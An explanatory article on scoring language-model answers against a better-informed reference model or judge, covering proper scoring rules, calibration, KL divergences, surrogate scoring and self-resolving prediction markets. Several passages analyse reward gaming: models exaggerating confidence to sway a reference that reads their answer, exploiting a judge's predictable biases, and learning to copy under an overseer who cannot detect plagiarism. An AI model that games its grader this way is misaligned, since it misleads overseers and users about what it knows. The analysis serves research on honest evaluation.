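# Grading AI outputs against a better-informed model instead of ground truth

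## What it means to grade a model against a better-informed one

Language models answer many questions whose answers people can't easily check. Researchers and developers often score these answers against the output of a second model that has access to more information, such as a search engine or the worked solution. They use the scores to compare and train models. The second model, or its output, is called the reference. It takes the place of ground truth, which is the fact the answer is about, such as the patient's actual disease or the correct solution to an equation.

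Suppose one copy of a model answers a medical question without looking anything up and writes out its reasoning. A second copy reads the question and the reasoning, searches a collection of medical literature, more than once if necessary, and then labels the reasoning sound or faulty. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind that searches textbooks and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In one version, the checker and the answering model both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, that model got 61% right with one attempt per question, and 66% when the most frequent answer from many attempts counted. The figure rose to 72% when the trained checker first removed the attempts it labeled faulty.

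Exam questions come with official answers, which is how Zhang and colleagues could count. Most of what patients ask a chatbot does not.

### Why ground truth is often missing

Ground truth is sometimes too expensive to obtain, sometimes available too late, and sometimes impossible for people to settle even with all the evidence. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give examples from public life. The causal effect of a policy is hard to verify, economic and political outcomes in the distant future can't help someone who must decide today where to live or work, and social media platforms have to rule on whether a post is misinformation, which is hard to determine. They propose paying each forecaster in a betting market according to how close the forecast comes to that of a later participant, who has seen more. They argue that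 such a participant can serve as "a reasonable proxy for the ground truth".

Long answers are especially laborious to check. A computer can check the result of an equation or run a program, but a biography several paragraphs long may contain fifty separate claims, and a person has to look up each one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, which splits an answer into single claims, searches the web for each, and asks a language model whether the evidence supports it. They cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to score answers while a model trains. This method uses the verdicts of a model with a search engine in place of ground truth for every claim.

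### How a score changes a model

Developers adjust a trained language model in two main ways. In fine-tuning on examples, they show the model questions with good answers, and training makes it more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A common method draws several answers to the same question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

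*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual way to train a model with a reward based on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a reward model, itself a language model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning, so people don't have to read each one.

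A judge is a language model that reads an answer and returns a verdict or score, often with no special training beyond a written instruction. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an instruction for comparing two assistants' answers and naming the better one, disregarding order and length. Judges save time and the cost of human labeling. They do well on everyday chat. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which answer was better. According to the same paper, it is still unknown whether a judge can match a skilled clinician on patients' open-ended questions.

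Saying that a score gives a model an incentive means only that training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. This can happen even if the model has no information about the score. The simplest reward in use gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward scores a lucky guess as highly as an answer based on knowledge, and gives an admission of ignorance the same zero as a wrong answer. As a side effect, it favors guessing over admitting ignorance, and it doesn't penalize a model for sounding sure.

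### More information is different from more ability

A reference model can have two advantages over the model it grades. It may be better informed, with evidence the other model lacks, or more capable, drawing better conclusions from the same evidence. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between the teacher models used in training. One teacher is a stronger model that reads the same input as the student. The other is the student itself, given extra material such as a reference solution. They use the term "privileged information" for such material, which is available during training but not when the model is used.

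There are several ways to give a reference more information:

- It can use tools. The judge in *OpenReward* (2025) has instructions to pause and look things up, in scientific papers for research questions and in Wikipedia for everyday ones.
- It can have more computing time. This case sits near the border with ability, because a copy that thinks longer reads no new document. It does reach intermediate results that the quick answer lacked, and those can count as evidence.
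- It can hold an answer key. In *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a clinical evaluation in Brazilian Portuguese, the judge receives the correct diagnosis next to the model's and decides whether the two are clinically equivalent.
- It can have hindsight, because it sees what happened after the answer.
- It can know about a planted error. Someone inserts a mistake into a text, and whoever then scores a critic's search for mistakes knows where one is.

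In practice, a judge often has both better judgment and more information, so separating their effects requires a deliberate comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 61.0% to 69.6% on MedQA with a judge they had trained on labeled reasoning but that could not search. Adding search raised the score to 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from better judgment, and searching the literature added about one point. Exam questions may understate the value of search because they test established knowledge that a model can have memorized. Still, the result suggests that not every success of a tool-using judge should be credited to its tools.

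A reference can also be better informed but less capable than the model it grades. The same researchers used a judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to sift the attempts of a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 76.0%, but a majority vote with no judge reached 75.3%, so the judge itself added 0.7 percentage points.

"The informed oversight problem" (2016), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of what an overseer must know. Suppose an overseer wants to train a system to make original art but cannot tell whether a picture is plagiarized, while the system has that information. If copying produces more impressive pictures, the overseer's approval trains the system to copy. Christiano asked for an overseer that has the same information as the system, at least where it bears on the quality of the work.

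A more intelligent grader is not necessarily better informed. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but a far better mathematician who sees only the product may be unable to recover them. Jessica Taylor's formal restatement of the problem, *informed oversight*, has an agent A that acts and an agent B that scores the action. B's score should be an efficient estimate of the action's real value from A's point of view, meaning that A, with all it knows, could not predict whether the score is too high or too low. One proposal is to let B see A's thought processes along with the action, but Taylor objects that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built.

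The requirement also applies to the medical case. A judge with access to all of PubMed has more medical information than the model it grades, but may still lack evidence that the model guessed. The graded model can have private information, meaning evidence the reference lacks, even when the reference is much better informed overall.

### Proper scoring rules and calibration

An honest report states what the model believes, with the confidence it has. Statisticians worked out how to reward such reports long before language models existed. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. McCarthy clearly stated the general principle in 1956.

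A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the average reward of a forecaster who reports P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that a forecaster who believes Q can do no better than to report Q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many writers, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, turn the sign around and treat the score as a penalty. The examples below do the same, so lower is better.

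Suppose a model gives an answer and states a probability q that it is right. The Brier rule sets the penalty at (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model actually assigns the answer a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by the model's own estimate. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30. For a model that assigns probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p.

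Squaring the distance between q and a matters because penalizing the plain distance would train a model to exaggerate. With the plain distance, the honest answer of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty would receive only 0.30.

The logarithmic rule gives a report of q a penalty of −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. For the same belief of 70%, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.61, a report of 0.9 has 0.76, and one of 0.99 has 1.39. The penalty has no upper limit, so a model that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, compared with 1 under the Brier rule. Both rules are strictly proper and in everyday use. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, and Good Judgment Open uses Brier's. The two rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

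Calibration is a related property of many reports taken together. A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the things it gives 70% turn out true. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts lack sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's word for how concentrated forecasts are. In their view, the aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

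Damani and colleagues turned this theory into a training reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence, and it receives one point if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty. A model that reports its true confidence p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does better with a likelier answer than with an obviously wrong one given with zero confidence, which incurs no penalty but receives no point. With the logarithmic penalty, the wrong answer can be the better choice, since its reward is still zero while an honest 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

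Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On question sets from outside the training, the gap was 0.21, still well below the 0.46 under the ordinary reward. The correct answers were available in these experiments, so the score depended on ground truth itself.

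### Three uses of a reference

A model can be graded on how well its probabilities match a reference's instead of against ground truth. Srinivasan and colleagues use the cross-entropy score, which averages the logarithmic rule over the reference's probabilities instead of applying it to the real outcome. If the reference assigns 80%, the penalty for a report q is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.8. A model that cannot see the reference's probability in advance does best to report the average probability it expects the reference to give. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the model may gain by misleading the reference if the reference sees the report first, or by shifting its report toward what everyone already believed if the reference does not.

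The extra evidence can also go to a judge, which reads it alongside the answer. This gives the model being graded an incentive to write whatever the judge will accept, including several answers at once in case one matches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a precaution against this in training a model to search the web. An answer that exactly matches the stored one earns a reward of one. An answer that does not match and exceeds a length limit, which depends on the stored answer, earns zero. Only the remaining answers go to a judge, which decides whether they mean the same as the stored one.

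A reference can also act as a teacher whose words the model learns to copy. Training then makes those words more probable, whether or not the model has grounds for them, instead of rewarding the model for persuading a grader. Su and colleagues found that when the teacher has seen the solution, the model picks up the teacher's confidence without the evidence behind it.

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability for whatever decides the score, so the rule does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a model gives a treatment a 70% chance of being safe, but has learned from earlier scores that the judge, relying on an outdated guideline, has a 95% chance of calling it safe. If the judge's verdict replaces the actual outcome, the model's best report under both the Brier and logarithmic rules is 95%.

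The score can mislead even when the reference model is right. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model in training was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A search confirms facts like these, so the answer scored very well for accuracy and detail, even though it told the reader almost nothing about Wildes. So for each way of giving the reference model more information, we need to ask what a model that maximizes the score would say, and under what conditions that matches what it believes.

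## When matching the reference and telling the truth are the same

Suppose the model and the reference each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The model's actual estimate is p, and it reports q. The reference gives r, which is not available to the model beforehand. The score compares q with r and does not use the real outcome. An honest report, q = p, can still be the model's best choice, but only if r relates to p in a particular way.

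### The best report is the average of what the reference may give

The cross-entropy score sets the penalty at

−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

For any fixed q this expression is linear in r, so the average penalty over several possible values of r equals the penalty at their average. If the model's expected value for r is m, its expected penalty is −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q). The slope of this with respect to q is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = m, and every other value of q gives a higher expected penalty.

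The average m equals the belief p if the reference has all the model's evidence, perhaps with more of its own, and draws the correct probability from the whole. The reason is the law of iterated expectations. Write A for the model's evidence and B for what only the reference has. Then

E[P(yes | A, B) | A] = P(yes | A).

This follows from averaging over everything B might turn out to be. If we multiply the chance of each possibility by the probability of "yes" in that case and add up the results, we get the total chance of "yes" given A, which is the probability the model already assigns. If new evidence would predictably raise that probability on average, the probability should already be higher.

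Suppose a model gives a treatment a 70% chance of being safe. The reference will read a trial report that the model has not seen. There is a 75% chance that the reference will then answer 0.9 and a 25% chance that it will answer 0.1. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the model's best answer is 0.70, even though the reference will not give that number. Any answer the model gives has the same expected penalty as it would if the logarithmic rule scored it against the real outcome, because both calculations depend only on the average of 0.70.

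The reference doesn't need the model's evidence as long as its probabilities are calibrated among cases in which the model has the same evidence. If the model assigns a 0.70 probability that a treatment is safe and the reference assigns 0.9, the treatment must be safe in 90% of the cases where the model has that evidence and the reference assigns 0.9. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which is measured over all cases together.

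### The part of the score that the model cannot change

The squared distance between q and r, which is the Brier rule with r in place of the outcome, leads to the same report. Write q − r as (q − m) + (m − r) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because m is the average of r, which leaves

E[(q − r)²] = (q − m)² + Var(r).

The variance of r does not depend on q, so the best report is again m. In the treatment example, the variance is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, which is the expected penalty for an honest report. The expected penalty for a report of 0.9 is 0.16.

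Graded against the real outcome, the honest report would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, which is 0.09 higher than when it is graded against the reference. That 0.09 is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the trial report, and it is also the reference's own expected penalty. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) states the general result that if two forecasters both use their information optimally, the one with more information gets the better expected score under any strictly proper rule.

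*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, calls the two parts the information gap and the reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast given all the material available at the time and the best forecast given what the model found. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the number the model states. In the treatment example, the information gap accounts for the 0.12, and any reporting gap adds (q − 0.70)². Better reporting removes only the added part. To reduce the 0.12, the model has to find the trial report.

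The same division holds for all the penalties known as Bregman divergences. Each measures how far a convex curve lies above its tangent line, and every strictly proper scoring rule has a corresponding Bregman divergence. *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) shows that in general the expected divergence is the spread of r around its average plus the divergence from that average to the report. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* derives the conditions a penalty must meet for the average to be the unique best prediction. All Bregman divergences meet them, but many other natural ways of comparing two answers don't.

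### Similar scores with different best reports

Suppose a developer turns the reference's probability into a verdict, "yes" above one half and "no" below, and rewards the model for matching it. In the treatment example, the verdict will be "yes" 75% of the time, so the model earns the most reward on average by always answering "yes", and its answer no longer shows its doubt. It would give the same answer if its own probability were 0.55, because the reference would still be more likely to end up at 0.9 than at 0.1.

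Asking for a probability and scoring it against the verdict with the logarithmic rule restores some of the doubt, but the best report is then 0.75, the chance that the verdict is "yes", because rounding 0.9 up to "yes" and 0.1 down to "no" discards the reference's uncertainty. Srinivasan and colleagues mention the alternative of drawing the verdict at random, with probability r of "yes". This keeps the reference's uncertainty, so the best report is 0.70 again. They prefer to average over r directly because the random draw adds noise to the score.

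The direction of comparison also matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL weights the comparison by the reference's probabilities:

KL(r‖q) = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

This is the cross-entropy penalty minus a term that depends only on r, so its best report is the average of r. Reverse KL weights the comparison by the model's probabilities:

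KL(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

The slope of the expected reverse KL is ln(q/(1 − q)) minus the average of ln(r/(1 − r)). The best report therefore averages the log odds of r instead of r itself. The log odds of 0.9 are ln 9, or 2.20, and those of 0.1 are −2.20. Their weighted average is 0.75 × 2.20 − 0.25 × 2.20 = 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. (That this equals the figure for rounded verdicts is a coincidence of the example.)

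| Score in the treatment example | Best report for a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, or forward KL | 0.70 |
| Squared distance from r | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic rule on a verdict drawn with probability r | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic rule on the rounded verdict | 0.75 |
| Reverse KL | 0.75 |
| Plain distance from r | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the rounded verdict | "yes" |

Scoring by absolute distance from r makes 0.90 the best report, because the median of r minimizes the expected distance and the reference here gives 0.9 more than half the time.

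The same two kinds of average appear when combining several experts' forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist whose three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The ordinary average is 35%, while averaging the log odds gives 31%. They show that the ordinary average corresponds to the Brier rule and the log-odds average to the logarithmic rule. Each is the forecast that, if it were the true probability, would make the experts least wrong under that rule. Choosing a forecast this way puts the pooled forecast first in the divergence, as reverse KL does with the model's report, whereas scoring a model by cross-entropy puts the reference first.

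The two directions of KL divergence differ much more near certainty. Suppose the reference has a 99% chance of giving 0.9 and a 1% chance of giving exactly 0, for an average of 0.89. Under reverse KL, any report above zero has an infinite expected penalty, so the best report is 0. A small chance that the reference gives something zero probability would therefore train the model to give it zero probability too.

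### When the model has evidence that the reference lacks

The argument fails when the model has private information, even if the score is suitable and the reference is calibrated. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first. The model has evidence of a kind that is right 80% of the time, and it points to "yes", so the model believes "yes" with probability 0.80. The reference has separate evidence of a kind that is right 70% of the time. It has not seen the model's evidence, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 if its own evidence points to "yes" and 0.3 otherwise.

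From the model's point of view, the reference's evidence can point to "yes" in two ways. Either "yes" is correct and the evidence is right, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or "no" is correct and the evidence is wrong, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These add up to 0.62, so the average of r is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548, and the best report is about 0.55. Under squared distance, an honest report of 0.80 would add 0.06 to the expected penalty.

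When the starting probability is one half and the reference's evidence is right with probability a, the best report is

0.5 + (2a − 1)²(p − 0.5).

If the reference's evidence is 99% accurate, the model's best report is 0.79, close to its belief. At 90% accuracy, the best report is 0.69. The 90% reference is still clearly better informed than the model, but scoring against it trains the model to hold back more than a third of what its own evidence supports. The best report is close to the model's belief only when the reference's evidence makes the model's own evidence nearly redundant.

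Several independent pieces of evidence can do this even if each is weak. Independent here means that, given the right answer, an error in one piece doesn't make an error in another more likely. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the distortion shrinks by a constant factor with each added piece. In the example, the best report rises from 0.55 to 0.61 when the reference has three pieces of 70% accurate evidence, and to 0.72 when it has ten. Ten articles that all repeat one faulty study would add little more than the study itself.

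The reference can also get the missing evidence by reading the model's answer, but then the model can influence the number used to score it.

### When the reference is wrong in a predictable way

A reference can have all the relevant evidence and still assign the wrong probabilities, and its average error then carries over in full to the best report. Suppose the reference in the treatment example is overconfident and gives 0.99 where the evidence supports 0.9, and 0.01 where it supports 0.1. The average becomes 0.745, and so does the best report. If the reference is instead biased toward approval and gives 0.95 and 0.15, the best report is 0.75.

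An error that the model cannot predict does no such harm. If the reference adds or subtracts 0.05 at random, the average stays at 0.70 and only the variance rises. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) examines how to score forecasts on questions such as whether people will have traveled to Mars by 2030 without waiting for the outcome. It replaces the outcome with a proxy, an estimate of the event's probability, and proves that the squared distance to the proxy is a strictly proper score if and only if the proxy is unbiased. An unbiased proxy equals the true probability on average, whatever that probability is, though any single value may be wrong. The real outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, because an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.70 and 0 otherwise averages 0.70, so the ordinary Brier rule is a special case.

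A reference can be calibrated and still be biased in the sense that matters here. Calibration is tested on the cases where the reference gave a particular number. Bias is tested by averaging the reference's numbers over all the cases where the model's belief is 0.8. The reference with 70% accurate evidence is calibrated but fails this test, because its average is 0.55 rather than 0.8.

Witkowski and colleagues tried the method on data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the United States intelligence community. After cleaning, they had 426 forecasters, 98 questions and 5,728 forecasts. For their proxy, they averaged all forecasts on a question and moved the average away from 0.50, so that 0.70 became 0.84. Scores against this proxy predicted a forecaster's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did, as long as the number of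 questions was small.

That result is about ranking people who had no reason to game the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues accept that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but say a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it, which they think is perhaps unlikely. In reinforcement learning, however, the same reference may score a very large number of a language model's answers, so a consistent bias can shape what the model writes even if nobody could describe the bias.

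### Correcting for known error rates

Some references return a plain verdict and get a certain share of verdicts wrong. If the developer has measured how often, the score can include a correction. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start with any strictly proper rule S, where S(q, 1) is the penalty if the true answer is "yes" and S(q, 0) the penalty if it is "no". Let e₁ be the chance that the reference returns "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the chance that it returns "yes" when the truth is "no". The corrected penalties are

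R(q, "yes") = [(1 − e₀) S(q, 1) − e₁ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(q, "no") = [(1 − e₁) S(q, 0) − e₀ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

The correction works because the errors cancel on average. Suppose the truth is "yes". The reference then returns "yes" with probability 1 − e₁ and "no" with probability e₁. In the sum of the two numerators weighted by these probabilities, the S(q, 0) terms have coefficients −(1 − e₁)e₁ and e₁(1 − e₁), so they cancel. The coefficient of S(q, 1) is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀ = 1 − e₁ − e₀, which cancels the denominator. This leaves S(q, 1), the penalty under the true answer. When the truth is "no", the same steps with the roles reversed give S(q, 0).

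If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, and a model gives its answer a 20% chance of being correct, the judge will accept the answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Under the ordinary Brier rule with the verdict in place of the truth, the model minimizes its expected penalty by claiming 42%, more than twice its belief. Under the corrected rule, claiming 20% has a penalty of 0.74 if the judge accepts and −0.26, in effect a bonus, if the judge rejects. The average penalty is 0.16, the same as under the Brier rule with the true answer. Claiming 42% raises the average to 0.21.

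The correction also works on the earlier case of private information. If the developer rounds the 70% accurate reference to a verdict, both error rates are 30%, and the model's best report under the corrected rule is again 0.80, even though the reference has no new information. The corrected score is noisier, because the correction multiplies the gap between the two possible scores by 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀), which is 2.5 here and would be 10 with error rates of 45%. If the error rates add up to one, the verdict is unrelated to the truth and no correction is possible.

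The method also requires the reference's errors to be independent of the model's evidence, given the truth. This is hard to ensure when the reference is a language model. Suppose the judge above still accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers overall, but accepts 60% of wrong answers that cite an official guideline. If an answer with such a citation has a 20% chance of being correct, the judge accepts it with probability 0.66. With a correction based on the overall rates, the model's best report is then 0.60 instead of 0.20. The developer would need separate error rates for every feature of an answer that the model can use to predict the judge's mistakes.

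Measuring error rates normally takes some questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate them from agreement alone, given many similar questions and at least three independent reports on each. They count how often one report is "yes", how often two are both "yes", and how often three all are. If b is the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", these three frequencies equal

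b(1 − e₁)ᵏ + (1 − b)e₀ᵏ for k = 1, 2 and 3,

which makes three equations in three unknowns. The designer must also know whether b is above or below one half, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would produce the same frequencies. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting scores tracked people's true accuracy better than earlier methods that had no access to the answers.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version, considers the case where everyone agrees to answer "yes" to everything. The equations then give e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 1, which add up to one, so the designer can recognize the reports as worthless and pay nothing. Shared mistakes are harder to catch. If three language models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they agree on the wrong answer, and under the equations, their agreement looks like accuracy.

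### When to defer to an expert's probabilities

Philosophers have studied a closely related question about people: when should someone replace their own probabilities with another person's? The traditional answer is Reflection, the principle that someone who learns that an expert's probability is r should adopt r. If a model satisfies Reflection with respect to the reference, then by the law of iterated expectations, its expectation of the reference's probability equals its own probability. Reflection is therefore sufficient for honest reporting under the cross-entropy score.

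*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that Reflection is too strict an account of deference. Real experts are often unsure how good their own judgment is. If you learn such an expert's exact probabilities, and that they are the expert ones, you have learned something the expert was not certain of, so adopting them unchanged would ignore part of what you know. The paper proposes that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own.

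They prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust: for any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. The preference is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours under every strictly proper accuracy measure. A better expected Brier score alone does not establish Total Trust, which matters for anyone who picks a reference because it did well on a single benchmark measure.

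Trusting an expert enough to hand over any decision does not make honest reporting the best strategy. In one of their examples, you consider two possibilities, a and b, equally likely. If a is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.9. If b is true, the expert gives b 0.8 and a 0.2. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you would gladly let it decide for you. But its probability for a averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so a model in your position, scored against this expert, would do best to report 0.55 instead of its own belief of 0.50.

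Conversely, the averages can match even when the expert is useless. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert" who always gives the truth a probability of 0.2. For a model that considers a and b equally likely, this expert's probability for a averages 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, so the honest report is the best one. The match holds only at that belief. A model that believes a with probability 0.9 would do best to report 0.26. This is why Witkowski and colleagues require the averages to match at every true probability.

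Expertise is also usually limited to certain subjects. The essay *local trust* gives the example of relying on the weather service about rain but ignoring it about share prices. It also describes a forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident when she gives a 75% chance. You would settle on 70% after hearing that forecast, but you would still rather bet on her forecasts than your own. In a more extreme case from a discussion below the essay, Alice gives rain a chance of either 60% or 40%, and you are certain that it will rain if she says 60% and stay dry if she says 40%.

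Suppose this second Alice is the reference, and the model believes there is an 80% chance of rain. Her probability will average 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the cross-entropy score trains the model to report 56%. Her rounded forecast is always right, so if the developer rounds it to "rain" or "no rain" and applies the logarithmic rule, the best report is the honest 80%. In the treatment example, however, rounding moved the best report away from the truth. The developer needs to know how the reference's stated confidence relates to its accuracy to choose between the two scores.

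## References that read the answer and can be swayed by it

In the earlier example of private information, a model that believed "yes" had a probability of 0.80 did best by reporting about 0.55, because the reference had not seen the model's evidence. Letting the reference read the report before giving its own probability could fix this, but it would also give the model some control over the probability it is scored against.

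Srinivasan and colleagues analyze this problem in a 2023 paper on self-resolving prediction markets, which appeared at EC, an economics and computation conference, in 2025. They work out how far a report can move the reference, how much other evidence the reference needs before a reporter can no longer gain by misleading it, and how a betting market could supply that evidence.

### How far a report moves the reference

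Suppose the model believes p and reports q, and the reference takes the report at face value and combines it with evidence of its own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the model should then expect the reference's probability to be, on average, the model's own belief plus an adjustment toward the report. Their formula can be rearranged as

m = p + w(q − p),

where m is the average and w is a weight between 0 and 1. To find w, take each value x that the reference's own evidence could have, and add up

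P(x | yes) P(x | no) / [q P(x | yes) + (1 − q) P(x | no)].

If the reference's evidence is unrelated to the answer, w is 1 and the report alone determines the reference's final judgment. If the evidence is conclusive, w is 0 and the report has no effect. If the report is honest, the adjustment is zero for any w, again by the law of iterated expectations.

The same formula covers a reference that cannot see the report, with the starting probability in place of q. This gives the 0.55 in the earlier example. The adjustment therefore remains when the report is hidden, but its target is fixed at the starting probability, where the model cannot move it.

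### Why exaggeration pays

An honest report matches the reference's average exactly, but the cross-entropy penalty depends on certainty as well as agreement. The penalty is 0.50 if the model and the reference both give 0.80, but only 0.20 if both give 0.95. A model that can pull the reference toward certainty may therefore gain more from doing so than it loses from imperfect agreement.

Suppose the model's evidence is right either 80% or 95% of the time, and the reference cannot check which. The model has the weaker evidence, so its confidence is 0.80, but it could claim 0.95. The table shows the results for references with different amounts of independent evidence, each piece 70% accurate.

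| Pieces of evidence the reference has | Weight w of a claim of 0.95 | Reference's average after that claim | Penalty for claiming 0.95 | Penalty for an honest 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With one piece, the false claim cuts the penalty by more than half. With ten, the false claim has only a small advantage, and with twenty, the honest report is better.

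In a more extreme case from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's evidence puts the probability of "yes" at 0.49, but different evidence would have put it at 0.99. The reference's own evidence changes the odds by only 1%. The penalty is about 0.69 for an honest report and about 0.06 for a false claim of 0.99, so the forecaster does best to report that "yes" is nearly certain even though it thinks "no" is slightly more likely.

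In general, the gain from reporting q instead of p is

(m − p) ln(q/(1 − q)) − KL(p‖q).

The first term is the benefit of moving the reference, and the second is the usual penalty for reporting a probability that differs from the true belief. In the first row of the table, the benefit is 0.43 and the penalty is 0.14. A false report can do better than an honest one only if it is further from one half than the true belief.

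Forward KL subtracts the reference's own uncertainty from the cross-entropy, and scoring by it removes most of this reward for certainty. In the first row, the gain from claiming 0.95 falls from 0.29 to 0.04. Some gain remains because new evidence moves a reference less when it starts near certainty, so an extreme claim also makes the reference easier to predict. Cross-entropy and forward KL have the same best report only when the reference can't see the answer.

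### Enough independent evidence to outweigh the report

How much evidence the reference needs depends on the quality of that evidence, which Srinivasan and colleagues describe with two numbers. The first, δ (delta), sets a minimum on how informative each piece is. This is measured with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for evidence unrelated to the truth and 0 for conclusive evidence. For each value a piece of evidence can have, the calculation multiplies the value's probability when the truth is "yes" by its probability when the truth is "no" and takes the square root. The coefficient is the sum of these roots. Each piece of evidence must have a coefficient of at most 1 − δ.

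The second number, η (eta), limits how strong any piece of evidence can be. Each value it can take must have a probability of at least η, whichever answer is true. This applies to the graded model's evidence too, so it caps how extreme a claim the reference will accept. Take evidence that points to "yes" or "no" and is equally reliable both ways. An accuracy of 80% gives a δ of 0.2, and an η of 0.1 rules out accuracy above 90%.

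If the reference has k independent pieces that the model cannot see, the size of the adjustment is at most

¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ.

With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the bracket is 9 − 0.11 = 8.89, so the bound is 2.22 × 0.8ᵏ. That is 0.0105 for 24 pieces and 0.0084 for 25, so keeping the adjustment below 0.01 takes 25 pieces. Keeping it below 0.001 takes only 35. With weaker evidence, the 0.01 limit takes far more pieces, 62 at 70% accuracy and 265 at 60%. These counts are for the worst case, and in the table, twenty pieces at 70% accuracy already bring the adjustment down to 0.03.

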